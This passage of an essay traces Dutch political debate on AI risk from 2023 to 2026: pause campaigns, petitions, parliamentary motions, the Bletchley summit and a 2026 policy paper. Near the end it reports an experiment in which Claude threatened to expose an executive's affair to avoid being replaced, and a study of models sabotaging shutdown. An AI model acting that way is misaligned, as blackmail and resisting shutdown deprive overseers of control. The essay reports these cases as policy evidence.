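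This is true of the pause in the letter, because ChatGPT would have stayed online. It is less obviously true of the pause Leijten described, because students could not use a chatbot to write their essays if nobody were allowed to use it. The reply also gives no reason to reject a pause as protection against future systems, which was why the signatories wanted one. Van Huffelen neither endorsed nor explicitly refused the proposal. She called the letter a boost for the Dutch and European approach and described investments, the AI Act and the work of the algorithm supervisor. In answer to the last question, about who advised the government on the ethics of AI, she named the WRR and the Rathenau Institute among others.

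### From a pause letter to a Dutch movement

Some Dutch campaigners wanted a pause much longer than six months. Joep Meindertsma had run a Dutch IT company before he became a full-time activist and co-founded PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Its supporters demonstrated outside OpenAI in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London in May 2023. PauseAI was still an informal movement then, and it gives 13 February 2024 as the founding date of its legal entity.

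Barten and Meindertsma jointly made the case for a pause in an article written before the British AI summit that autumn. An AI that can do most human tasks can also do AI research, they argued, and could therefore improve itself. Each improvement would make the next one easier, until the system was far more intelligent than people. It could then drive humans to extinction without hating them, as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, just as humans routinely drive animal species to extinction by growing food or expanding the economy.

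The two wanted governments to ban the training of any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Regulators could estimate a model's capability from the computing power used to train it, and adjust the limit as training became more efficient. The ban would be enforceable because only large companies and data centres could train such models. Development could continue once regulators were convinced that a particular model would not escape control.

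One reader objected to the article's comparison between superintelligence and the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The reader pointed out that the cleverer player does not always win if the opponent starts with a large enough advantage. People can beat a strong chess program if it plays without its queen. The objection weakens the claim that humans would certainly lose, but it does not show that they would keep their advantage while relying on AI for more and more work.

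The proposal gave the Netherlands a small role. Barten and Meindertsma noted that the leading laboratories were in the United States and Britain, so those countries could start a pause nationally and others would have to join through a treaty. The Dutch government could have argued for a pause abroad, but could not have stopped the most advanced training alone. ERO kept working on the idea and by 2025 was promoting a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", which Barten explained in the podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025).

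### A petition with less extinction in it

Meindertsma also helped start a more moderate campaign, the petition "Control AI: Politiek, neem controle over AI" ("Politicians, take control of AI"), published in June 2023. Security Management, a Dutch trade publication, names Kees Verhoeven and Mark Thiessen as the organisers. Verhoeven was a former member of parliament for D66, and Thiessen was a former campaign strategist for the VVD. The two government members responsible for AI came from the same two parties. Dozens of former politicians, academics and writers signed, including the essayist Bas Heijne and the columnist Sander Schimmelpenninck.

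The organisers wanted European rules that same year, with the Netherlands taking the lead. In an opinion piece in *de Volkskrant* they compared AI with the early internet, when policymakers had done too little about market power, privacy violations and disinformation. They asked every ministry to identify where AI would have a fundamental influence, and called for more scientific knowledge. The petition also demanded that people be able to tell when AI had produced a message or they were talking to a machine.

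The petition mentioned existential risk, but Meindertsma told van Heezik that his first version had given it more space. Fewer people would have signed that version, so the initiators shifted the emphasis to existing risks such as prejudice, disinformation and threats to privacy. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of how many prominent Dutch people feared extinction. Waag Futurelab and Bits of Freedom, two organisations concerned with technology and civil rights, still refused to sign. Van Heezik attributed this to an aversion among such groups to the subject of existential risk.

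Van Huffelen promised the House a response during a committee meeting on 13 June and gave it in a letter of 7 July (document 26643 no. 1056). The letter, from the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, dealt mostly with the government's own algorithms and answered the petition near the end. Van Huffelen wrote that the initiators were calling on politicians to take control, and that "we are doing that". She referred to the negotiations on the AI Act, where the cabinet wanted special attention for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and to the Council of Europe treaty, which countries outside Europe could also sign.

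On transparency, she promised to investigate how the government could always indicate when a decision was based on an algorithm or risk profile. This was narrower than the petition's demand, which also covered texts and chatbots from private companies. She did not respond to the passage on existential risk.

The petition had asked for more investment in research on the risks of AI, and Van Huffelen replied that the government was already investing heavily in "AI safety". She cited a programme led by the University of Amsterdam, with 51 partners and a total budget of 87 million euros, aimed especially at trustworthy and explainable AI. The description fits ROBUST, which the committee had heard about in January. Van Huffelen did not mention motion 986, which was about encouraging new research. By calling the existing programme AI safety, she made it look as though the government had already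 met the demand for more research.

Members would have had trouble checking such a claim. At the meeting where Van Huffelen promised the reply, Van Weerdenburg and Rajkowski presented their findings on AI in the budgets, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2023). They had pieced together three groups of goals from the documents, one of which was support for scientific research. They found that most of the goals were too vague to measure and that there was no government-wide overview of spending. Van Weerdenburg concluded that the House could not properly monitor AI policy. Van Huffelen promised to make the goals and spending visible in later budgets.

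### The dispute over distraction

The refusal of Waag and Bits of Freedom was part of a wider disagreement. In van Heezik's article, the main Dutch spokesman for the critics is Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology. Dobbe argued that stories about superintelligence draw attention away from the harm AI already does and help technology companies avoid regulation, because a company can discuss a hypothetical future system without changing the product it sells today. He said much of the interest in the subject was opportunism, encouraged by millions for think tanks and by prizes and scholarships for students.

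Meindertsma saw no conflict between the two concerns and said that people who worry about extinction also pay attention to other dangers. His own greatest fear was of something fairly near-term that would not require superintelligence. Criminals could use an AI that was better than a good hacker at finding security flaws to bring down the networks that food supplies and other essentials depend on.

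The Dutch record of 2023 offers little support for the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. All but one of the motions in the algorithms debate of 28 March concerned existing systems and data, and in June Van Huffelen gave present harms as her reason for not endorsing a pause. If anything, concern about present harms crowded out concern about future ones in The Hague. Dobbe and van Heezik had a stronger case in Britain, where the government had begun to speak of extinction while promising not to rush into regulation.

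It is harder to settle whether the campaign served technology companies. Barten and Meindertsma wanted to forbid those companies to build their next product, which suggests they were not acting on the industry's behalf. Meindertsma saw the power struggle at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back, as proof of a conflict between people who wanted to make money and scientists who feared the risks. Van Heezik also did not think the funding proved a conspiracy, but observed that attention to safety could help Anthropic, and with it Tallinn, compete against OpenAI. Dobbe's argument also holds if nobody had bad intentions. If a government adopts the campaigners' fears but ignores their demand for a pause, companies gain the prestige of building something dangerous and face no new rules.

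Dobbe also thought there was no scientific evidence that AI would cause extinction. Meindertsma asked how much that mattered when the stakes were so high, and thought it was enough that the scenarios were conceivable. That is a reasonable argument for research, which is how one would find out, but a weaker argument for banning a technology, because people can conceive of many disasters.

The last disagreement was about alignment. Dobbe doubted that engineers could build safety into an AI system at all. He said that no atomic bomb is safe, and not even a hammer is, because safety depends on how people use a thing and in what surroundings. He accused the existential-risk movement of pushing aside what engineers already knew about the safety of whole systems. The hammer comparison works well for the risk model in the benefits scandal, but less well for a system that pursues goals by itself,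 because a hammer does nothing when nobody is holding it.

Barten and Meindertsma also had doubts about alignment. In their joint article they wrote that people disagree about which values an AI should have, and that developers could not yet make large models reliably do what anyone wants. Dobbe's objection therefore applies less to them than to motion 986, in which Dekker-Abdulaziz presented alignment as the best principle for developing AI. Dobbe wanted independent teams from many disciplines to study all kinds of risk, instead of computer scientists with ties to the industry. The motion asked for research on "AI safety" without saying who should do it, so the government could have used it to fund either Dobbe's programme or ERO's.

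## Autumn 2023 and after: an advisory body, the Bletchley summit and a new House

Rutte's cabinet resigned in July 2023 after a dispute over asylum policy and stayed on as a caretaker until its successor took office a year later. By convention a caretaker cabinet avoids contentious new policy, so ministers could put off requests for new work on AI more easily than in the spring. The House still made several before the election of 22 November. In the same weeks the Dutch government agreed to an international declaration that warned of catastrophic harm from AI.

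### An analysis for every ministry

Laurens Dassen, who led the pro-European party Volt, raised AI in September 2023, during the annual debate between party leaders and the prime minister on the cabinet's budget plans. In *Motie van het lid Dassen c.s*, Dassen, Van Baarle and colleagues (2023) pointed to opportunities and risks for the labour market, the climate and human rights, and asked for an impact analysis per ministry, covering the government's use of AI, the jobs of the future, policymaking and "our way of working". This wording doesn't make clear whether a ministry should study its own offices or the part of society it deals with, so the health ministry, for example, could have reported on officials who use chatbots or on AI in hospitals.

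Eight members co-signed the motion, from Sylvana Simons on the left to Joost Eerdmans on the right, including Paternotte, whose party D66 sat in the cabinet. Rutte expected a lot of bureaucracy. Computable reported that he asked Dassen to hold the motion until Van Huffelen presented her vision on generative AI at the end of the year. The motion went to a vote anyway, and a large majority supported it.

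The cabinet then did roughly what Rutte had proposed. In *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen die betrekking hebben op de overheidsbrede visie*, officials listed the motion among those that the vision of January 2024 had answered wholly or in part. But the vision was one document for the whole government, not a set of analyses by ministry. Van Huffelen and colleagues also asked the Social and Economic Council, where employers, unions and independent experts advise the cabinet, for advice about AI and the future of work. In 2026 Dassen complained in *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* that Van Huffelen had disposed of his motion with a generic letter about clear frameworks and following developments closely.

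### Two motions about advice

On 18 October Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled two motions, in separate debates, about who should advise the government on AI. In a debate on an informal meeting of European telecoms ministers, they asked the government to examine whether a Dutch advisory body would be useful and whether an existing organisation could take on the role. The body would give quick advice on developments that affected society and could not wait for legislation.

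In the other debate, on digital government, *Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski* (2023) called for an independent "rapid response team" to be in place by the first quarter of 2024. The idea came from Van Huffelen, who had written in the newspaper *NRC* in September that she would start work on one. Experts from inside and outside the government would track the newest technology, respond quickly and preferably look ahead. Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski thus asked on the same day for a study of whether an advisory body was needed and for a team, to be set up within months, that would do much the same work. The requests are compatible if they saw the team as a stopgap, but they did not say so in the motion.

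To support the request for a team, they cited the WRR's advice to set up an AI coordination centre, although their parties had voted down Van Weerdenburg's motion for that centre in April. The team they wanted was smaller and would draw on existing working groups as far as possible.

The House adopted the motion on an advisory body the same day. In the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Telecomraad (informeel) 23-24 oktober 2023* (2023), the chair names sixteen groups in favour, from the SP to FVD, and none against. The motion on the rapid response team came up for a vote separately. Its outcome is harder to trace because officials later mixed up the two motions. In the annex of January 2024, they printed the request for a study under the number of the motion on the team and counted it as wholly or partly answered.

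A search of the House's motions on AI from September to December 2023 found none that mentioned human extinction, superintelligence or the British summit on AI safety. The search did not cover every speech, so a member may have raised these subjects in debate.

### The Netherlands at Bletchley Park

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, three weeks before the Dutch election. It covered "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models and their successors. UKTN (2023) reported that by early September Britain had invited only six of the 27 EU member states, including the Netherlands.

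The UK government's official list of participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Netherlands but no individuals' names. The Future of Life Institute and Conjecture, which had both supplied speakers for ERO's evenings in Amsterdam, are also on the list, but ERO itself is not, nor is any Dutch company or university. Two years later the Dutch central government told the House that a member of the government had attended, without saying which one (Rijksoverheid, 2025). The British summaries do not attribute remarks to countries, so they do not show what the Dutch representative said.

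The best-documented Dutch contribution came from Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, who chaired a discussion about AI in society on behalf of Stanford University, not the Dutch government. The summary of her session in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describes the risks of existing models as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Here, "existential" refers to institutions and rights, not to human survival.

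A parallel session, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, dealt with loss of control in ERO's sense. Participants thought that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human oversight. But they saw too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models, and thought that restrictions on development, or even a partial pause, might be suitable. Van Huffelen had left the question of a pause open in June, when she answered Leijten by pointing to present harms.

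### What the government agreed to

The 28 countries present and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models, through misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do.

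The declaration does not mention extinction or existential risk, and its term "catastrophic" can describe a disaster from which humanity recovers. It uses "alignment" more narrowly than Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion 986 does, referring only to human intent and not to "our norms and values".

The countries' commitments were loose. They agreed to identify the risks together, build a shared scientific understanding of them and develop risk-based policies, while recognising that national approaches might differ. Those policies could include tests, more transparency from companies and more expertise within governments. The countries also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They specified no sums of money and created no body to check compliance.

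The promise on research came seven months after the House had adopted motion 986, which the Dutch government had not yet answered. The government could have cited the declaration as a reason to take new action on the motion, or presented its part in the research network as an answer.

On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists France, Germany and Italy among the participants, but not the Netherlands, which took part only through the European Union. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants also discussed stricter ideas, such as making developers prove that a model is safe before releasing it, but left them for later summits.

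All the countries present supported a scientific report on frontier AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel drawn from the participating countries. Haroon Sheikh, one of the researchers behind the WRR's report on AI, joined the panel. The Netherlands was better known in the field of military AI. In a summary of the summit, the British chair welcomed the conference on the subject that the Dutch had organised with South Korea in February 2023, although military use was not a main topic at Bletchley.

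### Who told the House?

The British technology secretary reported to Parliament within a week of the summit. Her written statement of 9 November, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), listed the agreements and mentioned loss of control among the most pressing dangers. Two searches for a comparable letter to the Dutch House, sent before or after the summit, found none from 2023. The Dutch government may have mentioned the summit in a letter on another subject or in a committee meeting, but members would still have had little information with which to question the cabinet about its promises at Bletchley. In December 2025, the government mentioned its attendance in part of a paragraph about cooperation with the global South.

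After the summit, ERO did try to start a Dutch discussion by inviting academics, policymakers and other experts to drinks at Dudok, a café in The Hague, where it paid for the first round. Barten explained the summit's outcomes and discussed the role of the Netherlands, while Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute discussed the European AI Act, which was still under negotiation. ERO described the event as semi-public. According to its registration page, 32 people attended, a tenth of the attendance at ERO's first debate in Amsterdam. The page does not show whether any of them were members of parliament.

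### Losing grip

The election made Wilders's PVV the largest party and brought New Social Contract (NSC), founded that summer, into the House. NSC member Jesse Six Dijkstra included loss of control in a motion on 22 April 2024, when the committee on digital affairs had the letter that closed motion 986 on its agenda.

In *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s*, Six Dijkstra, Ceder and Rajkowski (2024) noted that most advanced AI development takes place outside Europe. They feared automated cyber sabotage, mass surveillance and large disinformation campaigns, and added a separate clause about the risk "that people lose their grip on advanced autonomous systems". They asked the government to work out how AI could threaten society and democracy and what the Netherlands could do to protect itself. They also asked it to write an international AI strategy for the diplomacy needed to counter the development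 and use of disruptive autonomous systems worldwide.

This was much more direct than motion 986, in which Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked for research. Six Dijkstra named a danger and wanted diplomats to work against the development of certain systems. "Losing grip" is still a broad phrase that could refer to a drone that picks its own targets or to a superintelligence. In May Six Dijkstra, Ceder and colleagues (2024) submitted an amended version with the same two requests, now also signed by Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA. It is unclear from the government's later letters how each party voted, but the cabinet promised to carry out the motion.

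The intelligence services and the national coordinator for counterterrorism supplied the first part in December 2024, concluding that AI would probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands. The cabinet was still working on the strategy in December 2025, and by then it described the United States and China as racing to be first to a breakthrough such as AGI. Rijksoverheid (2026) sent the strategy to the Senate on 3 July 2026, more than two years after the amended motion, and referred to a papal encyclical on AI as a sign of how intense the public debate had become.

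Rijksoverheid's *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* only partly fits the request. Its first goal is to make Dutch and European AI more competitive, its second is to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, and its third is responsible and safe use. The cabinet writes about the risks of misuse, of systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably, and of damage to human autonomy. This is milder than Six Dijkstra's clause, because people may be able to notice and correct unpredictable behaviour.

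The cabinet does make some commitments that people worried about existential risk would recognise. It wants to explore "compute governance" with like-minded countries, which means supervising the computing power that advanced AI requires. Barten and Meindertsma had proposed enforcing their limit on training in the same way in 2023. The cabinet also wants to join an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, and to examine whether a Dutch AI safety institute is desirable and feasible. It will report to the House every two years, which is slow given that the cabinet acknowledges in the same document that AI is developing faster than states can reach agreements.

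### The advisory body returns

On 29 September 2025, nearly two years after the House adopted the motion on an advisory body, members asked for one again. In *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra*, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025) wrote that the government had a blind spot for AI. They asked it to set up a council of independent experts who would advise on opportunities and risks without waiting for a minister to ask.

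Kathmann and Six Dijkstra's text left out the study that the 2023 motion had asked for. It also contained nothing as specific as the clause about losing grip, although Six Dijkstra had written that clause. The less specific wording probably made the text easier to support, and a council could have raised loss of control on its own initiative. But the council had evidently not been set up by the following summer, when Dassen put it on his list of proposals with the word "finally" in brackets.

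### Dassen and the end of humanity

In June 2026 Dassen presented a policy paper with his own proposals to the House. He argued that parliament was treating AI as just another promising innovation. By his count, members had tabled their first three motions on AI in 2022 and about 25 a year since, compared with 916 on asylum over the same period. Of the 69 motions on AI that he classified, 40 were mainly about opportunities and 29 expressed concern, but only eight asked for regulation. Such counts depend on the definition of AI. His must exclude, for example, the motion on nationality in risk models that followed the benefits scandal, because the House adopted it before 2022.

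Dassen opened his argument with an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude managed a company's email. Claude found out that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Dassen called this loss of control and asked what would happen if people tried to switch off an AI that ran the electricity grid. Anthropic had invented the company and the affair, so the result shows that a model can act this way under pressure but is weak evidence of how often one would. Dassen also cited a study in which eight of thirteen models sabotaged attempts to shut them down.

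He then wrote about the end of humanity, which no motion of 2023 had done. He quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence could cause it, and argued that without worldwide agreements the risk of "permanent damage to humanity as we know it" would remain too great. That wording is close to the usual definition of existential risk. Most of his seventeen proposals concern other problems, including lost jobs, the power of American technology companies and Europe's lack of its own computing capacity.

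To reduce the risk, Dassen wanted the Netherlands to form a coalition of medium-sized countries that would decide which AI was too dangerous to develop. These countries would then try to bring in the United States and China and, ideally, agree on a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argued that national rules were not enough because developers would move to the country with the fewest rules.

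States will only limit themselves if they can check that others do the same, and Dassen saw a special role for the Netherlands in such checks. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Governments could register those chips, attach sensors to data centres or build security features into the chips themselves, so that inspectors would notice large undeclared projects. In 2023 Barten and Meindertsma had expected the Netherlands mainly to follow the United States and Britain into a treaty. Dassen's argument gives the country more influence, but the checks do not yet exist in a form that inspectors could use, and he was asking for research into them. Somewhat awkwardly, he thought medium-sized countries suitable because they were not in the race for AI, but also wanted the government to pay for European computing power so that Europe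 could catch up.

Dassen's most urgent request was for a European summit on AI that same summer. On 25 June he questioned the cabinet about AI, including the American export ban on Anthropic's models, and the state secretary replied in writing on 30 June (Aerdts, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI*). In a motion the same day, Dassen noted that the cabinet saw no need for a summit and asked it to work for an emergency meeting of European leaders anyway (Dassen, 2026, *Motie van het lid Dassen*).

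Two days later he replaced the text with a softer one. *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen* (Dassen, 2026) asked only that the government urge António Costa, the president of the European Council, to hold an extra summit. Dassen dropped the deadline and the call for action, and added security to the list of subjects. In a companion motion he asked the government to study a tax on AI that could pay for retraining workers. None of these motions mentions loss of control or the end of humanity, although he had tried to alarm the House about both in his paper.
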